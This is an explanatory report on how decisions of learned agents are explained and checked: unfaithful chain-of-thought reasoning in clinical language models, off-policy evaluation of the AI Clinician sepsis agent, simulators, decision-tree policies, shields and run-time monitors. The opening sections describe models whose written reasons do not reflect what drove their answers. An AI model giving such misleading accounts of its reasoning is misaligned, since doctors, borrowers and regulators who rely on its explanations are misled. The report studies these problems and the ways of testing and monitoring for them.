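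When questions were edited to introduce a new detail, neither the reasoning nor the answer changed in 72.9 per cent of cases across the 11 models whose reasoning could be examined. The unchanged answers are not necessarily wrong, because two clinicians reviewed a sample of the edited questions and judged the original answer still defensible for 98.5 per cent of them. It is more worrying that the reasoning mentioned the new detail in only 10.5 per cent of cases. Deleting or altering steps in the reasoning also made almost no difference to most models' accuracy.

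Xu and colleagues call such reasoning decorative, meaning that it does not drive the answer. They distinguish it from unfaithful reasoning, which also misdescribes what did drive the answer. Their results may not apply to the best current systems, since most of the models they tested were small and exam questions may need less reasoning than a real case. *Right Answer, Wrong Reason* (2026) raises the related concern that a model can answer a clinical question correctly while citing concepts that had no effect on its answer. A doctor who checked only the answer would have no reason to doubt the explanation.

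### The case for using written reasons

Few patients or borrowers could use a table of action values, but a written explanation may help them even if it does not describe how the agent chose. Barez and colleagues give the example of a model that copies a diagnosis from similar cases but justifies it with textbook medicine. A doctor can check the textbook argument, but she may also conclude that the model reasons from textbook medicine, and trust it in a case where the copied diagnosis is wrong.

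Written reasoning can also reveal misconduct. An agent may need to work through a complicated plan in words, and the text is then part of how it reaches its decision. Barez and colleagues accept this and recommend that developers keep using chains of thought for monitoring and communication, but they object to treating them as sufficient explanations without further tests. In their sample of 1,000 chain-of-thought papers from 2024 and 2025, 14 of the 35 on medicine and 14 of the 37 on autonomous systems relied on written reasoning to make their methods interpretable or safe.

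Barez and colleagues defend holding software to a higher standard than people, who also invent reasons for their decisions. They argue that courts and employers can check a person's account against documents and other evidence, whereas developers often present a model's account with no such check. Researchers can also examine a model's internal calculations in a way they cannot examine a person's thoughts.

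An agent's written account is more useful to a regulator as evidence of a problem than as evidence that there is none. If a lending agent writes that it refused someone because of her neighbourhood, the regulator has good reason to investigate, but if the agent never mentions the neighbourhood, it may still have used it. A regulator could also accept written text as a plain-language version of a log, provided that a program checks the listed options and their ranking against the log.

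A regulator should not accept an agent's written explanation alone as proof of why it refused a loan or did not swerve. European and American law both require a lender's explanation to be faithful. A company that relies on such an explanation should have to show results from faithfulness tests on the same task and model version. It should also have to repeat the tests after retraining, because Barez and colleagues warn that further training could undo improvements in the faithfulness of a model's explanations.

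## Testing claims about actions that were not taken

The sepsis agent estimated that 80 per cent of patients like the invented patient would survive on the high dose of vasopressor. This estimate could be wrong even if the explanation of it is faithful. She received the low dose, so her record doesn't show how she would have done on the high one.

Researchers estimate what would have happened under a different treatment by looking at other patients. They judge a single dose by finding similar patients who received it, and a whole policy by finding patients whose doctors happened to treat them as the policy would have. Estimating a policy's performance from data recorded while someone else was making the decisions is called off-policy evaluation.

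### Reweighting old records

The most common approach is importance sampling, which Gottesman, Johansson and colleagues (2018), in *Evaluating Reinforcement Learning Algorithms in Observational Health Settings*, explain using sepsis as their example. It gives each patient's record a weight and averages the weighted results:

V = (w₁R₁ + w₂R₂ + … + w_N R_N) / N

Here V is the estimated value of the new policy, N is the number of patients, and R is the reward that each patient's treatment earned, such as 1 for survival and 0 for death. The weight w multiplies together one ratio for every step of the patient's treatment:

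w = [π_e(a₀ | s₀) / π_b(a₀ | s₀)] × [π_e(a₁ | s₁) / π_b(a₁ | s₁)] × …

Each ratio divides the probability that the new policy, π_e, would choose the treatment the patient received by the probability that doctors, π_b, would choose it. If the new policy always picks the same treatment in a given state, the numerator is 1 when the doctors gave that treatment and 0 otherwise, so a single disagreement removes the whole record from the estimate.

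If doctors agree with the policy half the time at each of 10 steps, they agree at all 10 with probability (1/2)¹⁰, so about 1 record in 1,024 matches. That record gets a weight of 1,024 because it also represents all the others.

In a database of 10,240 patients, about ten records would match, and each survivor among them would add 10 percentage points to the estimated survival rate. If twelve records happened to match and all twelve patients survived, the estimate would be 120 per cent. Weighted importance sampling keeps the estimate within the possible range by dividing by the sum of the weights instead of the number of patients. This introduces some bias, and the estimate still depends on the same twelve patients.

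Importance sampling also needs overlap, meaning that doctors must sometimes have given the treatment the policy would choose in each situation. Weighting cannot make up for a treatment that nobody received. Researchers can check overlap by counting the patients in each situation who received that treatment. The method also assumes no hidden confounding, so the records must contain everything that influenced both the treatment and the outcome. Gottesman and colleagues point out that no statistical test can rule out hidden confounding, so someone who knows the disease has to judge whether the records leave out anything important.

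Researchers also have to estimate how likely doctors were to choose each dose, because hospitals don't record this. *Reinforcement Learning in Healthcare* (2019) warns that the result depends critically on the accuracy of these estimates. If researchers estimate that doctors agree with the policy 45 per cent of the time at each step, when the true figure is 50 per cent, the weight of a matching ten-step record rises from 1,024 to about 2,900.

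### Twenty patients on the high dose

A single decision is easier to study than a sequence of ten, but the records may still contain too few relevant cases. Suppose a hospital has records of 1,000 patients who resemble the hypothetical patient.

| Treatment | Patients | Survivors | Survival | 95 per cent interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fluids only | 680 | 503 | 74% | 71–77% |
| Low vasopressor dose | 300 | 234 | 78% | 73–82% |
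| High vasopressor dose | 20 | 16 | 80% | 58–92% |

The agent valued the high dose at 0.70, which is its survival estimate of 0.80 minus penalties of 0.10. Survival rates between 0.58 and 0.92 would give values from 0.48 to 0.82, so the gap of 0.01 between the two vasopressor doses is too small to show which is better. If one more of the 20 patients had lived, the high dose's value would have been 0.75 and the agent would have recommended it.

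Even this overstates the evidence, because doctors, not the agent, chose these 20 patients' later treatment. If the doctors agreed with the agent half the time at each of the next two decisions, only about five of the 20 records would match the agent's policy after the high dose.

Hidden confounding is a separate problem. It would arise if doctors gave the high dose more readily to patients who looked as if they were deteriorating, and nobody recorded how the patients looked.

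| How the patient looked | Survived on the low dose | Survived on the high dose |
|---|---|---|
| Stable | 198 of 240 (82.5%) | 9 of 10 (90%) |
| Deteriorating | 36 of 60 (60%) | 7 of 10 (70%) |
| All patients | 234 of 300 (78%) | 16 of 20 (80%) |

The high dose does better by 7.5 points among stable patients and by 10 points among deteriorating ones, but by only 2 points overall, because half of the patients who received it were already deteriorating. If the high-dose group had contained the same share of deteriorating patients as the low-dose group, its survival rate would have been 86 per cent, and the agent would have valued the high dose at 0.76 and ranked it first. More records of the same kind would narrow the interval around the misleading figure of 80 per cent without correcting the error.

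Gottesman and colleagues found a similar pattern in real data. Their agents tended to recommend minimal treatment for the sickest patients. Doctors had treated nearly all of these patients aggressively and many had died, so the agents rated a rarely tried treatment above one with known bad results.

Steroids for sepsis raise the same difficulty. Bologheanu, Kapral and colleagues (2023), in *Development of a Reinforcement Learning Algorithm to Optimize Corticosteroid Therapy*, trained an agent on 3,051 intensive care admissions in Amsterdam. In the test data, the agent withheld steroids on 62 per cent of days, compared with 52 per cent for the doctors, and its estimated performance was better. But doctors had traditionally reserved steroids for sicker patients, and the researchers expected this to bias the agent towards withholding them. The records alone cannot show how much of the agent's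 withholding was medically justified.

### How researchers built the AI Clinician

The best-known attempt to learn treatment from such records is the AI Clinician. Komorowski, Celi and colleagues (2018) presented it in *The Artificial Intelligence Clinician learns optimal treatment strategies for sepsis* as reliably better on average than human doctors. They developed it on 17,083 intensive care admissions at a Boston teaching hospital and tested it on 79,073 admissions elsewhere in the United States.

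The researchers used up to 72 hours of each patient's record, and a clustering algorithm sorted the four-hour periods into the system's 750 states. Its 25 treatments combine five levels of fluid with five of vasopressor, with no dose as one of the levels for each. The agent gained 100 points if the patient survived and lost 100 if the patient died. The researchers removed transitions that appeared fewer than five times, to keep the agent away from treatments doctors rarely gave.

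The patient model estimated from the remaining records does not account for earlier states. Habli and colleagues note that the agent could therefore recommend sudden changes in vasopressor dose, which doctors usually avoid.

The researchers built 500 versions of the agent from different random selections of the data and kept the one with the highest cautious estimate of performance. On the outside data, the median value estimated by weighted importance sampling was 84.5 for the agent and 56.9 for the doctors. The agent recommended less fluid on average than the doctors gave, and recommended vasopressors 30 per cent of the time, compared with the doctors' 17 per cent. Mortality was lowest among patients whose actual doses were close to the recommended ones.

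There is reason to doubt the agent's value of 84.5. Each four-hour step discounts the final reward by 1 per cent, so over about 13 steps the two values correspond to survival rates of roughly 98 per cent for the agent and 82 per cent for the doctors. The doctors' figure is close to the 84 per cent of patients who actually survived. The agent's figure would mean preventing most deaths from sepsis by adjusting two treatments, but Komorowski and colleagues note that new treatments had failed to reduce sepsis mortality for more than a decade.

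### Why giving no drugs looked so good

Gottesman and colleagues had already shown how such figures can arise. Their paper appeared a few months before the AI Clinician's results, and three of the AI Clinician's developers co-wrote it. They trained a similar agent, also with 750 states and 25 treatments, and set aside 3,855 patients to test it. On average, only 25 of those patients had received exactly the treatments the agent recommended. These 25 were not typical, because they stayed in intensive care for an average of about 15 hours, compared with about 52 for patients in general. Even a policy that always chose the doctors' most common treatment matched the care of only 167 patients.

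One estimator gave its highest rating to a policy of never using fluids or vasopressors. The only patients whose treatment matched that policy were those whose doctors had seen no need for either, and most of them were likely to survive anyway.

To keep more patients in their evaluation, the AI Clinician's developers calculated the weights as if the agent would choose its recommended treatment 99 per cent of the time and one of the other 24 in the remaining 1 per cent. No record then has a weight of exactly zero. But if that 1 per cent is split equally among the 24, each disagreement gives a record about 1/2,400 of the weight that agreement would, so a small group of patients can still dominate the result.

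Gottesman and colleagues also tested the argument that a policy must be good if patients do best when their doses match its recommendations. They drew the same graph for a policy that chose treatments at random and for one that never treated anyone. Both produced much the same U-shaped curve, with the lowest mortality where the doses matched. Sicker patients receive larger doses and die more often, and most of the recommended doses were small, so the patients whose doses differed most from the recommendations were mainly the very sick.

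The 750 states are another source of doubt. In an experiment with 100 states, repeating the clustering from different random starting points produced agents that recommended the same treatment as the original one only about 26 per cent of the time. The ranking of doses that a doctor gets from such an agent could therefore depend on a random number that the engineers used during development.

### The dispute over the AI Clinician

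Jeter, Josef and colleagues (2019), in *Does the “Artificial Intelligence Clinician” learn optimal treatment strategies for sepsis*, noticed the same pattern in the AI Clinician's own results, where giving no drugs scored higher than the doctors did in most of its 500 versions. They argued that the evaluation hardly tested the agent on hard cases. If a doctor treats a very sick patient correctly and the patient dies anyway, the death lowers the doctors' score. If the agent would have treated that patient differently, the case has almost no weight in the agent's score, whether its choice would have helped or harmed.

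Jeter and colleagues also rebuilt the system with 5,366 patients who had all received both drugs. In one patient's record, their agent recommended no treatment for hours while blood pressure stayed below the usual target of 65 mmHg. They partly blamed this on the original design, which rewarded only survival and ignored blood pressure during treatment. They also criticised the four-hour periods, because vasopressors work almost at once and a patient's pressure can collapse and recover within one period. The summary of that period might then show a normal pressure alongside a vasopressor, and the agent could learn to give the drug to patients who do not need it.

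The developers responded in *Understanding the Artificial Intelligence Clinician and optimal treatment strategies for sepsis* (Komorowski, Celi and colleagues, 2019). They fairly objected that the rebuilt agent was a different model trained on a fraction of the data, and that one patient proves nothing about it. They also defended the reward, citing trials in which treatments that improved blood pressure or urine output led to worse survival.

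They explained that the no-drug policy scored highly because the estimate counted only the healthiest patients. They denied that the same effect had inflated the AI Clinician's score, pointing out that it recommended more vasopressor than doctors gave. This shows that the agent was not simply recommending less treatment, but it does not show that the patients who counted towards its score were typical.

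The developers reported that in 513 of the 750 states, more than 5 per cent of patients had received the recommended treatment. This overlap is reassuring for a single decision but much less so for a sequence of decisions. If doctors chose the recommended treatment 5 per cent of the time at each of three steps, only 1 record in 8,000 would match the recommendations at all three. The developers accepted that off-policy evaluation is very difficult, and described the system as "nowhere near ready" for use as a medical device.

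### Checking for dangerous recommendations

Some of the developers later studied how often the agent recommends something experts consider dangerous, which can be measured more reliably from old records. *Assuring the safety of AI-based clinical decision support systems* (Festor, Jia and colleagues, 2022) defined four hazards and counted how often doctors had created them.

| Hazard | Share of at-risk cases in which doctors did this |
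|---|---|
| No vasopressor and little or no fluid, despite very low blood pressure | 54% |
| Maximum vasopressor dose, despite high blood pressure | 2.5% |
| No fluid, despite low blood pressure and signs of too little fluid | 54% |
| Maximum fluid dose, despite normal blood pressure and signs of fluid overload | 37% |

The AI Clinician recommended three of the hazardous actions significantly less often than doctors took them. The difference was not significant for withholding fluid from patients who seemed to need it. The researchers then retrained the agent with a 30-point penalty for each hazardous choice. Across 984,269 decision points, doctors made 21,489 hazardous choices, the original agent recommended 20,079 and the retrained agent recommended 18,929.

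These counts compare an agent's recommendations with a written list of choices, so they don't require predicting what would have happened to any patient. They partly address the criticism from Jeter and colleagues, since the agent left very low blood pressure untreated less often than doctors had. But the list came from expert opinion and published research, and a choice on it was not always a mistake. When doctors tolerated low pressure, the patients tended to be otherwise fairly well, and the doctors may have had reasons that are not in the records.

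Festor and colleagues also estimated the value of each policy from the records. The original agent scored 99.5, the retrained agent 90 and the doctors 0. If survival was still worth 100 points and death −100, these scores would mean that almost every patient would live under the original agent and that half had died under the doctors. Neither result is believable, so the counts are much better evidence than the scores.

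### Evidence from 2025 and 2026

Experiments since then have shown how doctors respond to the AI Clinician's advice, but not whether patients live longer when doctors follow it. Other research on AI in intensive care has also relied on old records. Nguyen and colleagues cite a review of 95 studies of AI for mechanical ventilation. It found that 88 per cent were retrospective analyses from a single centre and 89 per cent had a high risk of bias. Nguyen and colleagues also warn that a model can perform worse as medical practice changes. The AI Clinician learned from patients treated between 2001 and 2012, and doctors have since become more cautious with fluid.

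Two designs from 2026 match advice that Gottesman and colleagues gave in 2018. Pei and colleagues' sepsis system stays close to what doctors do, and Fuentes-Vicente and colleagues' set-valued method can offer more than one treatment.

A policy that stays close to doctors' practice leaves far more records to learn from. If doctors agree with the policy 80 per cent of the time at each of 10 steps, about 1 record in 9 matches it, compared with 1 in 1,024 if they agree 50 per cent of the time. But such a policy can't discover a treatment very different from current practice. At best, it can help the average doctor treat patients as the best doctors already do.

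### What simulators can show

Engineers can test an alternative action in a simulator as often as they like, without risk to anyone. But the simulator has to predict how people, bodies or markets would have responded, and it is usually least reliable for actions that are rare in real life.

The AI Clinician's developers used their model of patients as a simulator. Under the doctors' policy, it predicted that 22.47 per cent of patients would die, almost exactly the real figure of 22.5 per cent. This shows that the model could reproduce the results of the care doctors gave, but not that it was right about the care they did not give, which was supposed to be the source of the agent's advantage. In Gottesman and colleagues' experiment, a similar model estimated the learned policy's value at about 70, although they calculated that a value of 50 already meant that nobody died.

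Researchers have nevertheless based claims about mortality on such models. Liu and colleagues describe an agent that set blood glucose targets for patients with sepsis. Its developers simulated patients from the transitions in old records and estimated that keeping glucose within the recommended ranges would reduce mortality from 31 to 24.7 per cent. Any confounding in those records carried over to the simulated patients.

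Driving simulators have much better physics to work with, but they also have to predict other road users. In the case of the car that hit a cyclist, suppose an investigator simulates the swerve and an oncoming driver comes into view 30 metres away at 54 km/h. Whether the swerve appears safe depends on the reaction time assumed for that driver. If she reacts in half a second and brakes at 7 metres per second squared, she stops after about 24 metres and avoids a collision. If she takes a second and a half to react, she needs about 39 metres and the cars collide head-on.

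Some simulators avoid this choice by replaying recorded traffic, but then the other drivers do not react. The oncoming car would continue along its recorded path even if the swerving car were in its way, so the swerve might look more dangerous than it was. Checking the simulator against ordinary driving would not reveal the problem, because ordinary drivers seldom swerve into the oncoming lane.

For a trading agent, replayed data produce the opposite error, making an action look cheaper than it would be. If a simulator lets the agent sell any number of shares at the day's recorded prices, selling all 120,000 at once appears to cost nothing, because the sale doesn't lower the price and no shares are left unsold. In the earlier example, where each 10,000 shares in a slice lower the price by one cent, the same sale would cost €14,400, compared with €5,000 for the best schedule. An agent trained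 in the simulator would learn to sell everything immediately, and its explanation that this was the cheapest option would be faithful, though wrong once the fall in price is counted.

A simulator gives better evidence when its result stays the same under every reasonable assumption. If the swerve fails even when the oncoming driver reacts unusually fast, the investigator can be fairly confident that braking was the better choice. If the result changes with the driver's reaction time, the investigator should report both results.

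### What randomised trials add

Randomisation removes hidden confounding. If a coin toss decides between the low and high doses, how sick a patient looks cannot influence which dose she receives. Each dose also has a known probability of one half, so researchers do not have to estimate it from the doctors' past behaviour.

The AI Clinician generally advised giving less fluid and more vasopressor, and trials have already tested that approach. According to Nguyen and colleagues, one trial found that restricting fluid in intensive care did not reduce mortality, and another found the same for giving vasopressors earlier with less fluid. A more personalised approach did better in the ANDROMEDA-SHOCK-2 trial, where patients needed organ support for less time. Doctors gave extra fluid only to patients whose circulation responded to it, and started vasopressors early in those whose blood pressure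 suggested widened vessels. None of these trials tested the AI Clinician, whose recommendations vary from patient to patient, but they give little support to the idea that adjusting these two treatments could prevent most deaths.

A trial needs many patients to detect a small difference between doses. For an 80 per cent chance of detecting a difference between 78 and 80 per cent survival, it would need about 6,500 patients on each dose. A hospital system could enrol them over several years, randomising only patients for whom the agent rates the doses about equally and the doctor agrees. Randomisation is also easiest to justify for these patients.

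Some actions cannot ethically be tested in a trial, such as withholding treatment from patients with dangerously low blood pressure or swerving a car into oncoming traffic. To evaluate them, investigators have to rely on simulation, expert judgement and the few cases where somebody took the action anyway.

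## Readable policies and enforced limits

Some claims about rejected actions are too dangerous or expensive to test. Engineers can reduce the number of such claims by using a policy that people can read, or by enforcing a limit that stops the policy from taking certain actions.

### The argument for readable models

Cynthia Rudin (2018) argues in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* that organisations should replace opaque models instead of explaining them. An explanation is usually a second, simpler model that imitates the first. A perfect imitation would make the original unnecessary. If the imitation agrees with the original 90 per cent of the time, one explanation in ten is wrong, and the user cannot tell which. Over ten decisions, each with an independent 90 per cent chance of agreement, the imitation would match the original on all ten only 35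 per cent of the time.

Rudin also calls it a myth that readable models must be less accurate, at least for structured data with meaningful features. When she helped to predict failures in New York's electrical grid, the algorithms differed in performance by at most 1 per cent. Being able to read the model helped more, because it exposed problems in the data. American courts use COMPAS, a commercial tool with more than 130 inputs, to predict rearrest. Rudin describes a three-rule model, based only on age and past crimes, that is just as accurate.

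These examples are single predictions, whereas a controller must also handle the situations its own actions create. A readable policy can also inherit errors from its data, such as a bias against high doses, although a doctor would be more likely to notice them.

### Teaching a tree to imitate a network

A decision tree is a series of questions, such as whether blood pressure is below 58, that ends in an action. Saulières counts 54 works that learn a readable policy directly and 34 that train a readable imitation of an opaque one, half of them using decision trees. An influential example is VIPER, which Bastani, Pu and Solar-Lezama (2018), in *Verifiable Reinforcement Learning via Policy Extraction*, designed to produce policies that a computer can check. It works as follows:

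1. The trained network acts, and the program records each situation and the network's choice.
2. The program trains a tree on a sample of these records.
3. The tree acts, and the network labels each situation the tree gets into with the action it would have chosen.
4. The program adds these records to the rest and trains a new tree. After many rounds, it keeps the best one.

The third step matters because a tree's mistakes lead to situations that the network would have avoided. The sampling in the second step favours situations where a wrong action could cost a lot. Each situation s gets the weight

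V(s) − min Q(s, a)

which is the network's estimate of the value of its own policy minus its estimate for the worst available action. For the invented sepsis patient, the weight is 0.71 − 0.66 = 0.05. A patient whose treatments had values of 0.70, 0.40 and 0.20 would have a weight of 0.50 and be ten times as likely to appear in the sample. This is a sensible way to preserve performance, but it means the tree may copy the network least accurately where the options are close. A doctor may still want to know why the network preferred one of them.

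In 2018, VIPER produced a decision tree with 769 nodes (questions and actions together) that played the video game Pong perfectly. An earlier imitation method, which did not weight situations by how much a mistake would matter, needed 7,967 nodes. For a simplified version of Pong, VIPER produced a tree with 31 nodes, and Bastani and colleagues used a logic solver to check whether it could ever lose. The solver showed that it could, because the paddle sometimes wavered when the ball started near the edge of the screen. They added one question to the tree and then proved that it would never lose. Each check took less than five seconds.

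The original network did not lose from that starting position, so the imitation had introduced a new fault. But Bastani and colleagues could rule out other faults in the repaired tree, while they had no way of knowing whether the network had any. The proof also depends on the model of the game. For the task of balancing a pole on a cart, they proved that a tree with a single question was safe, but only for the first ten steps and with simplified physics.

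### What a tree shows about the alternatives

Suppose that engineers extract this small tree from the sepsis agent:

| Mean blood pressure | Age | Treatment |
|---|---|---|
| 65 mmHg or higher | Any | Fluids only |
| Between 58 and 65 | Over 60 | Low vasopressor dose |
| Between 58 and 65 | 60 or under | High vasopressor dose |
| 58 or lower | Any | High vasopressor dose |

A doctor can see all three options and every threshold between them. The patient, who is 71 and has a pressure of 62, would get the high dose if her pressure fell to 58. She would also get it at 54, which a search for the nearest change in a neural network could not guarantee. For larger trees, Bastani and colleagues calculate the exact distance to the nearest situation with a different action. Their program finds the closest point in each branch that ends in another action and takes the smallest distance, but that point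 may describe a patient who could not exist.

The tree does not show the agent's estimate of patient survival on each dose, or that the two doses had almost equal values. Engineers could print the network's estimates beside each treatment, but the tree chooses by thresholds and does not use them.

The tree also omits kidney disease, which would have led the original agent to choose the high dose. The tree explains treatment choices exactly if the hospital uses it to make them. If the original agent still chooses, the tree predicts the wrong dose for a 71-year-old who has the same blood pressure but also has kidney disease.

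Some readable policies rank the possible actions. *Evaluating Interpretable Reinforcement Learning by Distilling Policies into Programs* (Kohler, Delfosse and colleagues, 2025) presents a policy for a simple driving task as three equations. Each equation scores one action using two measurements, and the policy takes the action with the highest score. The scores show how close the decision was, but they come from imitating a network's choices, so they are not predictions of reward.

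People may be able to trace a single decision through a large tree, but they can hardly keep the whole policy in mind. The Pong tree contains 384 questions, and if it were evenly balanced, each decision would pass through about nine of them. *Interpretable and Editable Programmatic Tree Policies for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) argues that people cannot do the computations of VIPER's deep trees themselves.

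### What readability costs

Ringer and Tokic (2026), in *Interpretable reinforcement learning with decision-tree pruning*, measured the gap between networks and the trees extracted from them. They allowed each tree up to 1,024 endpoints. These are some of their results:

| Simulated task | Network's average score | Tree's average score | Tree as share of network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Balancing a pole | 500 | 488 | 98% |
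| Swimming robot | 355 | 355 | 100% |
| Moon landing, separate actions | 149 | 233 | 156% |
| Moon landing, continuous actions | 262 | 236 | 90% |
| Running robot (HalfCheetah) | 8,898 | 5,023 | 56% |
| Walking robot (Walker2d) | 3,917 | 1,815 | 46% |

The trees lost little or no performance on easy tasks but a great deal on the running and walking robots. Ringer and Tokic think the limit on tree size probably caused the large losses. VIPER's results are consistent with this, since a tree with 9,757 nodes scored 4,014 on the running task against its network's 4,189, but a tree that size is far too large to read. In one of the moon-landing tasks, the tree did better than the network, perhaps because the network had fitted its training data too closely.

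Kohler and colleagues found much the same pattern in about 40,000 extracted policies. The policies almost always matched the networks on simple control tasks, but on average they fell short on simulated robots and Atari games. No form of policy offered the best compromise across all tasks. The researchers measured readability by a program's size and running time instead of testing people, so a doctor might still be able to follow a policy that scored low.

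Ringer and Tokic also tried to make their trees smaller by removing the branches that the policy uses least, then checking that the average score had not fallen too far. On the moon-landing task with continuous actions, this reduced a tree from 1,024 endpoints to 32, and the score fell from 237 to 206. Removing rarely used branches could be dangerous in medicine. Suppose a branch applies to one patient in a thousand and raises that patient's chance of survival from 20 to 60 per cent. Removing it would lower average survival by only 0.04 percentage points, which a check on the average could easily miss.

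*So, Tell Me About Your Policy* (Dispoto, Bonetti and Restelli, 2025) extracts simple policies, such as linear ones, from trading and other agents. The method can learn from experience collected earlier, which suits a firm that doesn't want to experiment with live orders.

These recent tests are still much simpler than driving from camera images. For the Atari games, Kohler and colleagues gave the policies the positions of objects instead of pixels. A readable driving policy would similarly need another program to find cyclists and parked vans, and that program might be as opaque as the network the policy was meant to replace.

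### Starting from doctors' disagreements

Another way to keep a policy short is to make recommendations only where doctors disagree. *An interpretable RL framework for pre-deployment modeling in ICU hypotension management* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2022) does this for low blood pressure in intensive care, using data from 15,653 hospital stays. Its policy has four options: no treatment, fluids only, vasopressors only, or both.

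To find the disagreements, the researchers trained a program to predict which treatment doctors had given. The program learned how much weight to give each measurement and used these weights to calculate how similar two patients were. A situation counted as a decision point if doctors had given at least two treatments to very similar patients, with at least 20 such patients for each treatment.

The researchers then grouped the decision points into regions. The program split a region if patients who received different treatments there also differed too much in their measurements, since doctors might have had good reason to treat them differently. This process reduced 102,844 hourly records to 19 regions. The policy recommends a treatment in each region and follows usual practice everywhere else.

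A policy this small fits on one page. For each region, charts show the average patient, what doctors did, what the policy recommends, and how measurements such as blood pressure changed after each treatment. A decision tree leaves out these changes. However, they are averages from old records and could reflect which patients doctors chose to treat rather than the effect of the treatment.

The charts showed some doubtful advice. In the two regions with the most severe low blood pressure, two of the three versions of the policy recommended no treatment. Zhang and colleagues suggest that the algorithm learned that treatment had little benefit because these patients often died regardless of what doctors did. Gottesman and colleagues' sepsis agents made the same kind of recommendation, but in these charts a doctor can find it by reading 19 entries. The policy also recommended both fluids and vasopressors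 for some patients who had already received a lot of both, although doctors may have held back in such cases to keep fluid out of the lungs.

Focusing on disagreements also leaves more records for evaluation. The estimates for the new policies were based on the equivalent of 705 to 785 patient records, compared with 1,000 for current practice. All three policies scored better than the doctors, but hidden differences between patients could explain the difference in scores. When the researchers read the notes of 50 patients whose doctors had departed from the policy, they found no reasons for the specific treatments.

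The method makes no recommendation when every doctor gives the same treatment, so it cannot improve on that treatment. It also ignores doses, so it would treat the low and high vasopressor doses as the same option.

### Blocking actions with a shield

An enforced limit can work even when nobody can read the policy. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues, 2017) proposes a shield, a program that prevents an agent from breaking a formal rule. The rule can cover a sequence of events, for example "whenever a valve is opened, it stays open for at least three seconds".

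Engineers compute the shield in advance from the rule and a simplified model of the environment. They treat control as a game in which the environment makes the worst moves the model allows, and they find every state from which it could force a violation. The shield then forbids any action that could lead to one of these states, so a car heading for a cliff has to slow down well before the edge. Otherwise, the shield is supposed to interfere as little as possible.

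A shield can give the agent a list of safe actions before it chooses, much as a mask does, or replace an unsafe choice with a safe one afterwards. An investigator would learn more from a log of the second design, because it could show both the agent's original choice and the shield's replacement.

Suppose a shield had forbidden the car that hit a cyclist from entering an oncoming lane it could not fully see. If that left only braking, the rule would completely explain why the car did not swerve. But a limit often leaves several actions available. If a shield forbade treating the sepsis patient with fluids alone, the agent could still choose either vasopressor dose, and her daughter could not learn from the shield why the agent chose the low one.

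A shield restricts a system more when its model is more cautious. In the cyclist example, a shield that allowed for someone falling into the lane 17 metres ahead would have kept the car to about 50 km/h, slow enough to stop in time. Allowing for a fall 8 metres ahead would have lowered the limit to about 33 km/h. If the model had left out such falls, the shield would have permitted 54 km/h, and braking after the cyclist fell could not have prevented the collision.

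*Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) presents a tool that generates the environment model automatically, so users do not have to write or inspect it. The demonstrations use small grid worlds, where an agent crosses slippery ground beside lava or avoids an opponent. A hospital has no exact description of a patient from which to generate such a model. If nobody has inspected the model, it may also be impossible to explain why the shield excluded a treatment.

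### Handing over to a simpler controller

Aviation engineers use a related method called run-time assurance. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021) describes how it saved a student pilot who lost consciousness during a turn over Arizona in May 2016. His F-16 fighter went into a dive, and a ground-collision system detected the danger, levelled the wings and pulled the aircraft up less than 3,000 feet above the ground.

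The same arrangement can supervise a learned controller. A monitor checks the aircraft's state and sometimes the controller's commands, and hands control to a backup when necessary. The monitor has to act while the backup can still succeed. Hobbs and colleagues give the example of a car travelling at 100 miles per hour, two feet from a wall, which has not yet broken the rule against hitting the wall but is no longer safe. Other designs adjust the controller's commands just enough to keep the aircraft safe, instead of switching to a backup.

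The main standard is ASTM's *Standard Practice for Methods to Safely Bound Behavior of Aircraft Systems* (2021), known as F3269. ASTM wrote it with drones in mind, and one of its worked examples is a machine-learning autopilot. Nagarajan, Kannan and colleagues explain its main requirements in *ASTM F3269*, a paper written while the current edition was in preparation. The monitor, the switch and the backup must all meet the level of assurance that the controller's task would otherwise require. The controller may operate only in conditions where a monitor can detect misbehaviour and a backup can keep the aircraft safe.

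Newer designs relax parts of this arrangement. *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS* (Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues, 2021) replaces advance verification of the backup with checks during operation. It proves that the design would prevent collisions between simulated F-16s even though the neural networks flying them sometimes gave unsafe commands. *Neural Simplex Architecture* (Phan, Grosu and colleagues, 2019) lets the system return control to the neural controller after the danger has passed, and tests this on an artificial pancreas, among other examples. Because control can switch back and forth, an investigator would need a record of which controller was in charge at each moment.

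A simple backup makes the most dangerous moments easier to explain, because engineers can describe what triggered it and what it was designed to do. The learned controller's ordinary choices remain as opaque as before. Hobbs and colleagues point out that engineers can update the controller without verifying the safety mechanism again, but they also warn that run-time assurance does not remove the need for some confidence in the main controller. The updated controller may rank the permitted actions differently without anyone having reviewed the change.

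The approach would be hard to apply to the sepsis patient's vasopressor pump, which has no obviously safe fallback. ASTM's standard allows a person to act as the backup, so a hospital could likewise use an alarm to call a nurse to take control, but she would not learn from the alarm how the possible doses compared.
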